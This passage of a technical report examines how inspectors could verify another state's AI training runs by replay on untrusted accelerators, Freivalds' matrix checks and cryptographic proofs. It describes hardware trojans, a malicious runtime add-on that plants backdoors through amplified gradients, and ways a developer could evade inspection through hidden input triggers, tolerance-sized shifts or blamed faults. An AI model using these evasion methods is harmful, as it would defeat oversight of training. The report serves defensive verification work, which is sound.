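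Cankaya has demonstrated this with a program that imitates an accelerator's rounding for Qwen3 4B, an already trained model with about 4 billion weights. The program is a proof of concept that Cankaya has not optimised for speed, and slowness could be a serious obstacle when verifying training. If the 10,000-fold overhead that an expert described to Baker and colleagues applied here, 280 accelerator-days of replay would become more than 7,600 accelerator-years.

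The developer could instead run the original training in a way that other chips can reproduce easily. Verde, a system that Cankaya cites, gets identical results from a language model on several types of Nvidia GPU by fixing the order of operations and using 32-bit numbers. Those GPUs all come from one designer, so this is weaker evidence that an Nvidia chip and an Ascend could produce identical results.

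One reader objected that exact replay would fail if any part of the system were unpredictable, including the math libraries, the communication between chips, the custom code and the supply of training data. Any software update could introduce such a fault.

Cankaya answered that repeated runs under fixed conditions normally do give identical results, at least for finished models. The exceptions found in tests were operations in which several processes update the same number in an unpredictable order. The reader accepted this but maintained that training was harder. Google DeepMind's training of the first Gemini model shows that training can be deterministic too, though Google also designed the accelerators.

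Cross-checks also require that the pairs share no flaw. Suppose each of three pairs has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that lets a particular false step pass. If the flaws are independent, all three pairs fail together one time in a million, but if the flaws come from a part that all three share, the chance is still 1%. Cankaya therefore wants components from separate supply chains and as little common software as possible. This will be difficult for accelerators, because the industry relies on a few foundries, memory makers and suppliers of design software.

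The two requirements conflict when a US inspector chooses an executor to replay a Chinese run. Nvidia accelerators are unlikely to contain the same trojan as the developer's Ascend chips, but their arithmetic differs, so the inspector must either allow a wider tolerance or imitate the Ascend's rounding, which is slow. Cankaya's design also allows the inspector to use Ascend chips as untrusted executors. The results should then match closely, but the inspector's and the developer's executors might contain the same trojan and return the same wrong weights.

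In that case the cross-check would reveal nothing, and blinding would be the inspector's only protection against a false pass. To depend less on blinding, the inspector would need a way to test the Ascend's arithmetic on its own slower chip without repeating the whole calculation.

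## The third answer: checking the arithmetic of an untrusted chip

Some calculations take far less work to check than to perform. No computer today can find the two prime factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number, but anyone who has the factors can multiply them and compare the result. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in AI training, is also easier to check than to perform, though the difference is smaller. A slow chip that the inspector trusts can therefore check the matrix products from a fast, untrusted accelerator, even if the accelerator contains the same trojan as the developer's chips.

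### Freivalds' test

Multiplying two n × n matrices, A and B, takes n³ multiplications and about as many additions, because each of the n² entries in the product is a sum of n terms. Multiplying a matrix by a vector (a single column of n numbers) takes only n² multiplications and about as many additions.

In 1977 the mathematician Rusins Freivalds used this difference to design a test. The accelerator returns a matrix C, which should equal AB. The trusted chip then draws a vector r whose entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and checks whether

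$A(Br) = Cr$

It multiplies B by r first, then A by the result, so it never has to multiply two matrices. Take a small example in which the accelerator returns 23 where the correct entry is 22:

$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 6\\ 7 & 8\end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix}19 & 22\\ 43 & 50\end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix}19 & 23\\ 43 & 50\end{pmatrix}$

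If r = (0, 1), the left side is (22, 50) and the right side is (23, 50), which exposes the error. If r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), because r multiplies the wrong entry by zero. Two of the four possible vectors reveal the error.

The odds are at least as good for any wrong C. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, d, in some row i and column j. Row i of Dr equals d × r_j plus a sum that does not involve r_j. Whatever the other entries of r are, row i is zero for at most one of the two values of r_j. A wrong C therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and k independent rounds with probability at most 2^−k. In exact arithmetic, a correct C always passes.

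For n = 8,192, computing the full product takes 2n³ operations, or about 1.1 trillion. One round of the check requires three matrix-vector products, which take 6n² operations, or about 400 million, roughly 2,700 times fewer. Twenty rounds take about 0.7% as many operations as the full product, and a wrong C has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing all of them.

Choosing the random entries of r from a larger set reduces the number of rounds needed. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) gives a version in which each entry comes from a set S, and a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/|S|. If S contains about a million numbers, one round is as good as twenty rounds with zeros and ones.

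The trusted chip must not draw r until it has received C. A trojan that had r = (1, 0) in advance could change anything in the second column of the example's product without failing the test. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a protocol that fixes the claimed product before drawing the secret vector. The test does not need blinding, because even an accelerator that has received the developer's claimed result cannot get a wrong product accepted more often than the bound allows.

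In practice the test takes longer than its operation count would imply. Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, timed ten rounds on three chips from Apple, AMD and Nvidia. At n = 8,192 the rounds took 2.1% to 4.7% as long as the product itself, compared with about 0.4% expected from the operation count. Matrix-vector products leave much of a fast chip idle while it waits for data from memory. The problem should be smaller on a slow trusted chip, where the gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed is narrower.

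### Checking a training step

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. In training, each linear layer needs three products:

| Purpose | Product |
| --- | --- |
| Compute the layer's output | $Y = XW$ |
| Pass the gradient back to the previous layer | $G_X = G_Y W^T$ |
| Compute the gradient for the weights | $G_W = X^T G_Y$ |

X has one row for each token in the batch, W holds the weights, and each G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix in its subscript. The superscript T means that the matrix's rows and columns are swapped. Each product takes two operations per weight per token, so the three together account for the six in the earlier estimate for a training step. The trusted chip can test all three products. For the output Y, it compares X(Wr) with Yr.

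For b tokens and an n × n weight matrix, the three products cost 6bn² operations and one round of tests costs 6n² + 12bn. The ratio is

$\dfrac{6n^2 + 12bn}{6bn^2} = \dfrac{1}{b} + \dfrac{2}{n}$

With millions of tokens in a batch, 1/b is negligible, and one round requires about 2/n as much computation as the original work, or one part in 4,096 for n = 8,192.

The earlier example had a trillion weights, a batch of four million tokens and 2.4 × 10^19 operations. If all the weights are in matrices of this size, twenty rounds take about 1.2 × 10^17 operations. The small jointly made chip, at a billion operations a second, would need almost four years, compared with 760 years to repeat the step, which is still too slow to be useful. A chip from a trusted older fab that performed a trillion operations a second could finish in about 33 hours.

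The test saves so much work only because training processes many tokens at once. When a trained model writes a single reply, it generates tokens one at a time, so each layer multiplies a matrix by a single vector. *Maverick* (2026) points out that testing such a product takes about as much work as computing it.

Moving the data may take longer than the arithmetic. The accelerator has to return an output and a gradient for each of about 15,000 weight matrices. At two bytes per number, that is about 2 petabytes per training step, which would take nearly two days to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. The inspector would need many links or have to test only some of the matrix products.

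The inspector could test a sample safely by having the accelerator commit to all its intermediate results with hashes, and then choosing at random which ones to check. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses this approach with cryptographic proofs of single layers, on models of up to 70 billion weights, although the result for the largest model comes from one run. This sampling, like random checks of training steps, would probably miss a change to a single product.

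### What the test leaves out

Freivalds' test checks only matrix products, not the nonlinear functions between linear layers, the loss, or the optimizer's update of the weights. It also does not show that the accelerator used the right data. An accelerator could multiply correctly but use a batch from a different run.

The trusted chip can do most of this remaining work itself. It starts from the committed weights and batch, tests each product, applies the nonlinear function, and uses the result as the input for the next test, so the accelerator cannot substitute other data between layers. Nonlinear functions take little computation because the work grows with the number of values, not with the size of the weight matrices. Tramèr and Boneh found that these functions took about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, an image classifier, on a single processor thread. The optimizer needs perhaps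 a dozen operations per weight, so a chip doing a trillion operations a second could update a trillion weights in about 12 seconds.

Attention, the part of a language model that compares tokens with one another, is harder to check. It also consists largely of matrix products, but these matrices are long and thin. With 8,192 tokens and 128 numbers per token, a round of the test takes about 120 times less work than the product, rather than thousands of times less. Common attention software also saves memory by not storing the full table of comparisons, so the developer would have to change the software or have the trusted chip recompute part of the work.

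### Rounding leaves room for small errors

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but accelerators round their results. A(Br) and Cr therefore differ slightly even when the accelerator works correctly, so the inspector has to accept differences below some tolerance. Repeating the check does not help against an error that stays within that tolerance every time.

Veit measured this by changing one entry of a correct product and running 20 rounds. On all three chips, the test never detected changes of half the tolerance or less and always detected changes of 1.5 times the tolerance.

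The tolerance is hardest to set for the 16-bit numbers common in training. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, explains that the standard formula works only if the number of terms in each sum times the relative rounding error is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 terms in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the figure is about 32. Khosla instead measured the rounding differences in 20,000 correct products and chose a tolerance that should cause one false alarm in a million products.

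With that tolerance, Khosla's test caught 304 of 400 errors (76%) in which one bit of a number's exponent was wrong, which at least doubles or halves the number. It caught none of 600 samples with errors in the lowest digits, which changed a number by roughly 0.4% to 3%. Khosla also cites Ma and colleagues, whose similar test missed the faults on 14 of 15 unhealthy production machines, even with more precise 32-bit numbers.

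These experiments used a checksum, which is Freivalds' test with every entry of r set to 1. Engineers use checksums to find accidental faults, but a trojan could evade one by adding an error to one entry and subtracting the same amount from another in the same row. A random r prevents this but doesn't solve the rounding problem.

Tolerances fitted to the level of precision or the type of operation work better than one generous figure for everything. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) measures a device's normal rounding error at each level of precision and allows three times that amount. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate range for each type of operation, using both mathematical limits and measured errors. The inspector could also ask for each sum before the accelerator rounds it to 16 bits, which would allow a tighter tolerance but double the data to transfer. Only whole-number arithmetic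 removes the need for a tolerance, and the developer would have to use it in the original run.

### Slalom and the problem of training

Tramèr and Boneh built Slalom in 2018 to run a trained neural network partly on untrusted hardware. A trusted enclave, which is a protected area inside an Intel processor, sent the linear layers to an ordinary Nvidia GPU, checked the results with Freivalds' method and computed the nonlinear functions itself.

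Slalom avoided rounding by converting the weights and inputs to whole numbers, which reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. With two rounds of checking per layer and about a million possible values for each random number, a GPU had less than one chance in 22 billion of getting a wrong result accepted from a 50-layer network. Slalom processed images 6 to 20 times as fast as the enclave alone.

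Part of this gain came from a shortcut that does not work for training. A finished model's weights stay the same, so the enclave can calculate Wr once, keep it secret, and use it for many inputs. In training, the weights change at every step, and their sizes vary too much for Slalom's simple conversion to whole numbers. Tramèr and Boneh thought Freivalds' test could still work with very large batches, but left training as an open problem.

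*GOAT* (2020) has a GPU perform the training steps and an enclave check a random selection of them. In tests on image classifiers, Freivalds' method made checking up to twice as fast as recomputing the products in full. This gain is far smaller than the 2,700-fold difference in operations, which suggests that other work, such as moving data in and out of the enclave, can cancel most of the saving.

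*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses Freivalds' test for a simpler purpose. It has a GPU multiply test matrices to measure how busy the GPU is, and uses Freivalds' method to check the answers. A training replay would need the same check on real weights and data, with a tolerance that a hostile state could not exploit.

### Chips that prove their work

Freivalds' test works only for matrix products. In 2016, Wahby and colleagues designed a system called Zebra so that a trusted chip could check a wider range of calculations. An advanced but untrusted foundry makes a fast proving chip, and a trusted foundry makes a slow checking chip. The two chips exchange messages during every calculation, and the system accepts the result only if the proof is valid.

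Zebra treats a calculation as layers of additions and multiplications on whole numbers. The proving chip returns the final output, and the checking chip sends it random queries about the last layer. The answers turn a claim about that layer into a claim about the layer before it. This continues back to the inputs, which the checking chip already has, so it can check the claim about them directly. A proving chip that returns a false output has to give consistent false answers all the way back, and the random queries make it extremely unlikely to succeed.

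Each step back relies on a method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds of questions (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

Wahby and colleagues estimated Zebra's costs from circuit designs and simulations, not from manufactured chips. They assumed a 350-nanometre trusted process and a 7-nanometre untrusted one. They compared the pair of chips with a single trusted chip that did the calculation without any proof:

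| Calculation | Zebra compared with the trusted chip alone |
| --- | --- |
| Number theoretic transform (used in signal processing and encryption), 1,024 points | About equal |
| The same transform, larger sizes | 2–3 times better |
| Several hundred encryption operations in parallel | About 2 times better |

Zebra had an advantage only when the trusted manufacturing process was more than a decade behind the untrusted one and the calculation involved tens of thousands of operations. Even then, it used orders of magnitude more resources than running the calculation on the untrusted chip without a proof.

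It also needed a supply of questions prepared in advance. At 10,000 calculations a second, a 10-terabyte hard drive of questions would last a day, after which a trusted party would have to deliver another. Wahby and colleagues averaged the computation needed to prepare them over several thousand checking chips. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, a 2017 follow-up by Wahby, Ji and colleagues, counts the computation for proving, checking and preparation together.

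Zebra is poorly suited to AI training. It requires whole-number arithmetic, and comparisons or operations on individual bits make the calculation much larger. For matrix products, Freivalds' test gives a similar assurance with much less computation. Tramèr and Boneh took the idea of pairing a trusted chip with an untrusted one from Wahby and colleagues, but found that the general proofs required too much computation for neural networks.

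### Circuit compilers against leaks

A chip can produce a correct proof and still leak secrets. *Secure Outsourcing of Circuit Manufacturing* (Ateniese, Kiayias and colleagues, 2016) addresses that problem with circuit compilers, which turn a trusted design into another that does the same job but remains safe if an untrusted foundry adds a trojan.

They propose two kinds. One uses verifiable computation, the family of proofs that includes Zebra's. The other uses secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without any of them seeing all the data. For example, a designer could split the secret number 42 into 17 and 25 and give each part to a different chip. If the split is random, neither part alone reveals anything about the secret. To add two numbers split this way, each chip adds the parts it holds, and the two results sum to the answer.

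The paper offers a formal security model and construction methods but no measurements from a chip. It also assumes an honest designer, so it would not cover an Ascend accelerator that Huawei had designed with a trojan. In a replay, the guarded room already makes leaks difficult, and splitting every weight and activation among several chips would add a lot of computation and communication.

### What zero-knowledge proofs cost now

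A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. If a developer could prove its training steps this way, the inspector would not need any device in the room with the weights. The developer could generate the proof on its own Ascend chips, because even a rigged chip could not feasibly produce a valid proof of a false result. The inspector would check the proof on an ordinary trusted computer.

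The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. Xia and colleagues compare several systems, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives the figure for Kaizen, a system for proving training steps.

| System | What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One step of limited fine-tuning | 3–13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds |
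| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | 882 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | One evaluation of a trained model | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

The times come from different hardware and security settings, so they are only roughly comparable. Checking a proof is much faster than producing one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a model with 7 billion weights and found that a proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. The same paper offers a far faster method, but it relies on both cryptography and an assumption about how internal values differ between models.

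Proofs are slow partly because they use whole numbers of up to about 256 bits, while AI chips are built for 8 or 16. Proofs also have to account for every intermediate value. According to Xia and colleagues, one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on one GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

VeriLoRA proves a step of fine-tuning in which a small set of added weights changes and the original model stays fixed. Even for this limited kind of training, the proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports only 17 to 31 seconds per step for the same kind of fine-tuning, but Xia and colleagues couldn't list a model size for it. zkLLMPoT limits the computation it needs by proving how well a finished model performs on inputs that an auditor chose.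 This doesn't show which steps produced the model, which a replay is meant to check.

Proofs for finished models are improving quickly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a pass over 4,096 tokens for a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself. They are also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Sable also replaces the original model with a whole-number version, which agreed with the original on the most likely next token in only 86% of cases.

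Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic that does hide the weights. On one Nvidia H100, it handles roughly 111 tokens a second for a model with about 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion. By default, each proof checks only one token, the model's top prediction for what follows a 1,024-token stretch.

These results don't include a comparable figure for a full training step of a large language model. If VeriLoRA's thousandfold overhead applied, proving 1,000 steps of the trillion-weight model would take 280,000 accelerator-days, compared with 280 to replay them. A developer with 10,000 accelerators would need 28 days to produce the proofs, or less than a day and a half at Sable's overhead of about 50. In either case, the developer would have to train the model from the start in arithmetic that the proof system could reproduce exactly.

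## What a corrupted accelerator could still do to a replay

Until proofs of training require much less computation, accelerators that may contain trojans will have to re-execute the training steps. Vetted fabs, tests and imaging are meant to keep trojans out of the replay machine. Cankaya's scheme assumes the executor is rigged, so it depends most on a rigged accelerator being unable to do much.

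A corrupted accelerator could cause a false pass or a false alarm in a replay, or leak the developer's secrets. The main published trojans for AI accelerators attack finished models rather than training, so any judgment about replay rests partly on extrapolation and simple arithmetic.

### Trojans built for AI accelerators

*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), an early paper on the subject, warned that a government might pressure a foundry or designer to alter chips meant for overseas products.

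An attacker who alters an accelerator at the factory doesn't yet know which models it will run. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) gets around this with a trojan that the attacker programs after the chip is in use. The attacker obtains a copy of the model, finds the smallest set of weight changes that will cause the desired error, and loads those changes into the trojan. As the model's weights stream into the accelerator, the trojan replaces the targeted ones with the altered values.

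The team put this trojan into a commercial Xilinx accelerator design running a traffic-sign recognition system. Replacing 30 weights, or 0.069% of the model, made the system classify stop signs as right-of-way signs whenever the image contained a certain pattern. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and did not slow it down.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) divided the attack between the model and the chip, which required even less circuitry. The attackers adjusted the model so that up to three of its neurons (units that each output one number) gave unusually high values when a particular pattern appeared in the input. The trojan read a few bits of those values and changed the model's final scores when the values were high. On an ordinary chip the model still gave correct answers, so tests of the model alone found nothing wrong. The added circuitry took as little as 0.01%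 of the chip's area and power. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) described another trojan that a specially prepared input activates.

None of these trojans has to alter a gradient or return a particular set of updated weights. Warnecke's trojan recognises its target by the weights that stream in, which change at every step of training. Amgain and colleagues limited their study to custom chips for small devices and excluded GPUs. Their method is still more relevant to replay than Warnecke's, because the signal comes from data the attacker supplies.

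### Does blinding prevent a false pass?

Suppose a developer declares one training step for a model with 10 billion weights. It secretly trained on other data, so the declared final weights do not follow from the declared batch. The argument that blinding will expose this has five parts:

1. The accelerator receives the starting weights, the batch and the code, but not the declared final weights.
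2. Nobody can send it those weights during the replay, because the room is isolated.
3. A small trojan cannot have them in storage. At two bytes each, 10 billion weights take up 20 GB.
4. The instructor compares all the weights, so getting a few right is not enough.
5. The accelerator therefore has to compute its answer from the declared inputs, and a correct computation will contradict the false declaration.

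Storing the false weights in the accelerator would be difficult. Fast on-chip memory usually takes six transistors per bit, so 20 GB would need 960 billion transistors, more than four times as many as Nvidia's Blackwell has. The separate memory stacks beside an accelerator could hold 20 GB, but the secret training would produce the false weights long after the chip left the factory, so someone would have to load them then.

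However, a trojan doesn't have to store an answer that it can calculate. In the earlier example with a single weight, w = 2, a correct training step gives 2.18. A trojan that doubles every gradient would return 2.36 without having received that number. Blinding therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the last step of the argument. The accelerator can return only what it can calculate from its inputs and the little data the trojan stores, but that calculation may differ from the declared one.

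### A message hidden in the inputs

The developer supplies those inputs and could hide the secret training batch in them. The accelerator could then recompute the false weights itself. At two bytes per token, a batch of four million tokens takes up about 8 MB, which is 1/2,500 the size of the final weights. The lowest bits of the starting weights alone could hold 1.25 GB.

The trojan would have to find this hidden batch and substitute it for the declared one, much as Warnecke's trojan substitutes weights. That would be far harder than anything in the published demonstrations, because a large model is spread over many accelerators, its position in memory depends on the software, and every accelerator would have to make the same substitution. A developer might instead prefer a short signal that switches on a simple rule already built into the chip.

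The instructor can remove many hiding places before it passes the inputs on by converting the text to a standard format, deleting unused fields and compiling the code from source. The lowest bits of the weights are harder to hide data in if the replay requires an exact match, because each step's starting weights are the final weights of the step before. A developer that altered those bits would make the earlier step's record false, and the inspector could check that step too. If the replay allowed a wide tolerance, the altered bits would pass.

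The inspector cannot rule out a short signal, since the developer chooses the training text and could use a rare sequence of words as the trigger. But if a trusted chip starts from the committed inputs and checks every matrix product with Freivalds' test, it will catch a substituted batch or a doubled gradient regardless of the trigger, provided the error exceeds the tolerance.

### The same flaw on both sides

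Blinding gives no protection if the original accelerators had the same trojan as the replay accelerators. Suppose both sets double the gradient of any training example that contains a hidden mark. The developer's run and the replay will produce the same wrong weights without either set receiving the other's results. The record will correctly describe what the chips did, but the weights will differ from those the declared code should have produced.

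The software attack in *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what a developer could gain from such a rule. It uses a malicious add-on for ONNX Runtime, a program that runs AI models on many kinds of chip. During training, the add-on reads the gradients before the optimizer uses them. When it detects a hidden pattern in a training image, it amplifies that image's gradient and inserts it again in later batches. One altered image was enough to plant a backdoor in image classifiers that worked more than 97% of the time, so an auditor inspecting the training data would have had almost nothing to find.

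If a trojan applied the same rule in both the original run and the replay, the two runs would produce matching weights. Building that rule into a chip would be harder, because the software gives the add-on labelled gradients, while a circuit receives only streams of numbers.

The inspector can avoid the shared trojan by replaying the step on accelerators from another designer and another foundry, but those accelerators do the arithmetic differently. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta trained tens of models on both Nvidia and AMD accelerators and that the training loss differed by no more than 0.3%. Similar loss is weak evidence that a replay matches the original training, because two very different sets of weights can have the same loss.

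A shared trojan does not weaken Freivalds' test, which needs no second accelerator for comparison.

### Many small deviations

A developer can exploit the tolerance without any trojan. Suppose the inspector accepts differences of up to 0.1% of the normal size of an update. If the developer shifts the weights by that much in the same direction at every one of 100,000 steps, the shifts add up to 100 full updates. Rounding errors in random directions mostly cancel, and would add up to only about a third of one update:

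$0.001 \times \sqrt{100{,}000} \approx 0.32$

Each replay starts afresh from a declared checkpoint, so the inspector would not notice the shifts building up. The inspector could look for a constant shift by averaging the differences from 1,000 replayed steps, which would shrink random errors about 32-fold but leave the shift unchanged. A developer that varied the shift's direction from step to step would be harder to catch this way, though its shifts would also add up more slowly.

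Requiring an exact match would leave no room for such shifts, and this now looks practical when the replay uses the same kind of chip. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SDCs in the Wild* that deterministic training at ByteDance had no measurable effect on speed, with step times within 0.01% of the usual. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that healthy machines running the same compiled program gave identical results.

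The drawback of replaying on identical accelerators is that they are the most likely to share a trojan. An inspector checking a run on Ascend chips could replay some steps on other Ascends, requiring an exact match, and check the matrix products from other steps on a chip it trusts. The replays would expose small shifts the developer had added to the record, and the product checks would expose larger errors that all the Ascends made. A small error that every Ascend made in the same way could still escape both.

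### False alarms and faulty chips

A trojan can cause a false alarm much more easily than a false pass. It only has to corrupt one number enough to exceed the tolerance, and it needs no information about the declared result.

Ordinary faults can have the same effect. In silent data corruption, a faulty chip produces a wrong result without any error message. Meta (2025) reports a rate of about one fault per thousand devices but gives no time period. Other figures come from single training runs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) lists the causes of interruptions on a Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, and Ma and colleagues cite reports on Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 3.

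| Training run | Reported problems |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini (Google) | One silent corruption every week or two |
| Llama 3 (Meta), about 16,000 GPUs | 6 interruptions from silent corruption in 54 days |
| Later report from Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 37 interruptions from numerical problems or silent corruption, 5.5% of all unexpected interruptions |

These are only the cases engineers noticed. At Google's rate, a 100-day run would have 7 to 14 silent corruptions. If the run had 100,000 steps and each corruption spoiled one, a random check of 1,000 steps would have roughly a 7% to 13% chance of including a spoiled one. An honest developer could therefore fail an inspection because of a fault in its original run.

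The replay accelerators can fail too. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 faulty GPUs from ByteDance and replayed the work that had exposed each fault. Some GPUs went wrong every time, and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. If a replay machine contains a GPU that corrupts one replay in 10,000, an inspector who runs 1,000 checks has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one false mismatch. If the GPU corrupts one in 100, the inspector should expect about ten false mismatches in the same number of checks.

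Most of these errors look like ordinary numbers. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent faults in a data-center GPU's circuitry and found that only 1.01% of the resulting silent corruptions were infinities or NaN ("not a number") values. Ma and colleagues compared 15 faulty machines with healthy ones and measured how much the faults changed the gradient in a single step. The largest change was 5.1% of the gradient's size on the worst machine and far smaller than normal rounding error on the best. A deliberate deviation could easily fall within that range.

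Either side could exploit the possibility of a faulty chip. A developer that has cheated can blame a real mismatch on a fault, while an inspector's government that wants to discredit the developer can present a real fault as evidence of cheating. The inspected party could also supply chips that fail often, so that nobody takes the inspection's warnings seriously.

A foundry could build in such failures. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) proposes swapping the input wires of some of an accelerator's adders. Since a + b equals b + a, the results stay correct at first. But the swap changes which transistors are under electrical stress, and the more stressed ones age faster until the circuit becomes too slow and makes errors. In simulations, transformers, the networks behind language models, lost 14% of their accuracy on average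 after four years.

This sabotage would look like wear, a common cause of real faults. At ByteDance, about 40% of silent corruptions appeared around a year after the GPUs went into service, and only 25% showed up in tests beforehand. But the foundry could not choose which training step would fail, so the method would be better suited to discrediting inspections in general than to hiding a particular false step.

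### Tracing a mismatch to its cause

Factory-style tests are not enough to settle a dispute. Zheng and colleagues found that synthetic tests missed more than 60% of faulty GPUs, because a fault may occur only with particular data. ByteDance therefore replays the exact work that went wrong, in two stages.

The cluster splits into two groups that process the same batch. Wherever one part of the model passes its results to the next, the system hashes them and compares the two groups' hashes. The first difference shows which part of the model is affected. This adds about 3% to the running time and usually takes hours. Engineers then remove the suspect machines so training can resume.

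In the second stage, the suspect machines and a healthy group repeat the faulty step. The system compares every intermediate result, finds the first operation where the two groups differ, and traces the difference to one GPU. Repeated replays then confirm the fault. ByteDance has used the system on 40 incidents.

Two rival states could adapt this procedure if the developer committed to hashes of its intermediate results during the original run. The pattern of mismatches on different chips would narrow down the cause:

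| Result of repeating the step | Most likely cause |
| --- | --- |
| The mismatch disappears on the same chip | An intermittent fault in the replay machine |
| It stays with one chip, while others of the same model confirm the declaration | A faulty or individually altered chip |
| It appears on every chip of one model but not on other models | A rounding difference, a design bug or a trojan in the masks |
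| Every kind of chip contradicts the declaration in the same way | A fault in the original run, or a false record |

Once the two sides have found the first operation where their results differ, they can settle the dispute without a fast chip. Computing one entry in a product of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes about 16,000 operations. The small jointly made chip, at a billion operations a second, could do this in about 16 microseconds, as long as it followed the declared order of additions.

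Tracing an error to the arithmetic unit that made it would also let examiners start imaging the chip there, instead of searching the whole accelerator for a trojan. The payload would probably be near the error, though the trigger could be elsewhere on the chip. In the 2023 study, photographing one square millimetre took a day or two, and an accelerator's smaller features would take longer.

The hardest case is the last one in the table, because a fault in the original run and a false record both leave a declaration that no chip can reproduce. The size of the difference may help tell them apart, since a single silent corruption usually shifts the gradient by a few percent at most, while weights from a different run would differ far more. The inspector could also ask to test the GPU that did the original work, if the developer still has it. But some faults are intermittent, so a clean result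 would not prove that the developer lied.

An agreed limit on unexplained mismatches would make it harder for a developer to pass off cheating as hardware faults. Suppose experience shows that faults cause an average of one mismatch per 1,000 checks. If faults occur independently, the chance of five or more mismatches in 1,000 checks is about 0.4%, so five would justify a closer investigation. One or two would not, and a developer might need to falsify only one training step to succeed.

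Automatic fault detectors won't remove that opening. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a detector that triggers a recalculation when it finds signs of corruption. In tests on two small language models, it raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps and caught 71% and 63% of the injected faults. It caught just over 40% of faults that changed only ten numbers. Lei, Zheng and colleagues, in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, also found that existing methods either missed too many faults or slowed training too much.

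### What an inspector's chip could take

The developer has its own reason to fear a trojan, since the replay accelerators hold its weights and data. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists information theft among the possible purposes of trojans in AI accelerators. It also cites the Hermes Attack, in which someone with physical access to a computer recovers a complete model from unencrypted traffic between the CPU and the GPU. An inspector's device inside the replay machine might be able to record the same kind of traffic.

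Getting the data out of a guarded room is harder than collecting it. If the only output is "match" or "mismatch", each result carries at most one bit, so the inspector would need at least 160 billion results to extract 20 GB. A hidden radio transmitter sending 1,000 bits per second would need about five years, and shielding would slow it further. Isolation therefore protects the full set of weights well.

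It is less effective for small secrets. Rahaman and colleagues used their malicious add-on to steal settings such as the learning rate and the batch size. The add-on hid the settings in the finished model's weights, or trained the model to reveal them as ordinary English words in its answers. The researchers recovered the settings correctly in all 19 combinations of model and dataset they tried. These settings take up only a few bytes, but the researchers estimate that finding a good set for a model with 7 billion weights can take up to 20 days of GPU computation.

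The recomputed weights should stay in the room during a replay, so that a corrupted accelerator can't use them to leak data. The developer should also refuse to release the exact distance between the two sets of weights, because the accelerator could hide data in the last digits of that distance.

Secrets could also leave the room inside the devices themselves. Most accelerator memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but a trojan could copy a few secrets into the permanent memory that holds the firmware. The developer would therefore want to keep or destroy every device that had handled its data, but the inspector might want a suspect chip back for examination. The two sides could examine it inside the guarded room, or the inspector could take away unused chips from the same batch. Examining unused chips would reveal a trojan in the masks, but not one added to a single chip.

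### Firmware, drivers and undeclared chips

A trojan is a slow and inflexible way to cheat. The attacker has to choose the payload before fabrication, often years before the inspection, and cannot correct mistakes afterwards. Malicious firmware or a malicious driver (the program a computer uses to operate its accelerator) can do many of the same things. An attacker can write either in weeks and replace it if the inspection procedure changes.

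Rahaman and colleagues' add-on is the only attack among these demonstrations that interferes directly with training, and it needed no change to the chip. Five malware scanners found nothing suspicious in it. A digital signature would not have helped either, because it confirms who published a program, not whether the program is safe. The add-on had the most access in ONNX Runtime and less in PyTorch, a widely used program for training models.

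The inspector can in principle read and replace suspect software. But manufacturers often keep their firmware and parts of their drivers secret, so an inspector using Ascend or Nvidia accelerators might have to run some code it cannot read.

The limits of chip inspection favour checking the accelerator's results instead. Imaging an accelerator's circuitry reveals nothing about its firmware, and a chip from a trusted fab can still run a malicious driver. Blinding and Freivalds' test apply to the accelerator's output, so they work the same way whether a wrong answer comes from a trojan, a driver or an accidental fault.

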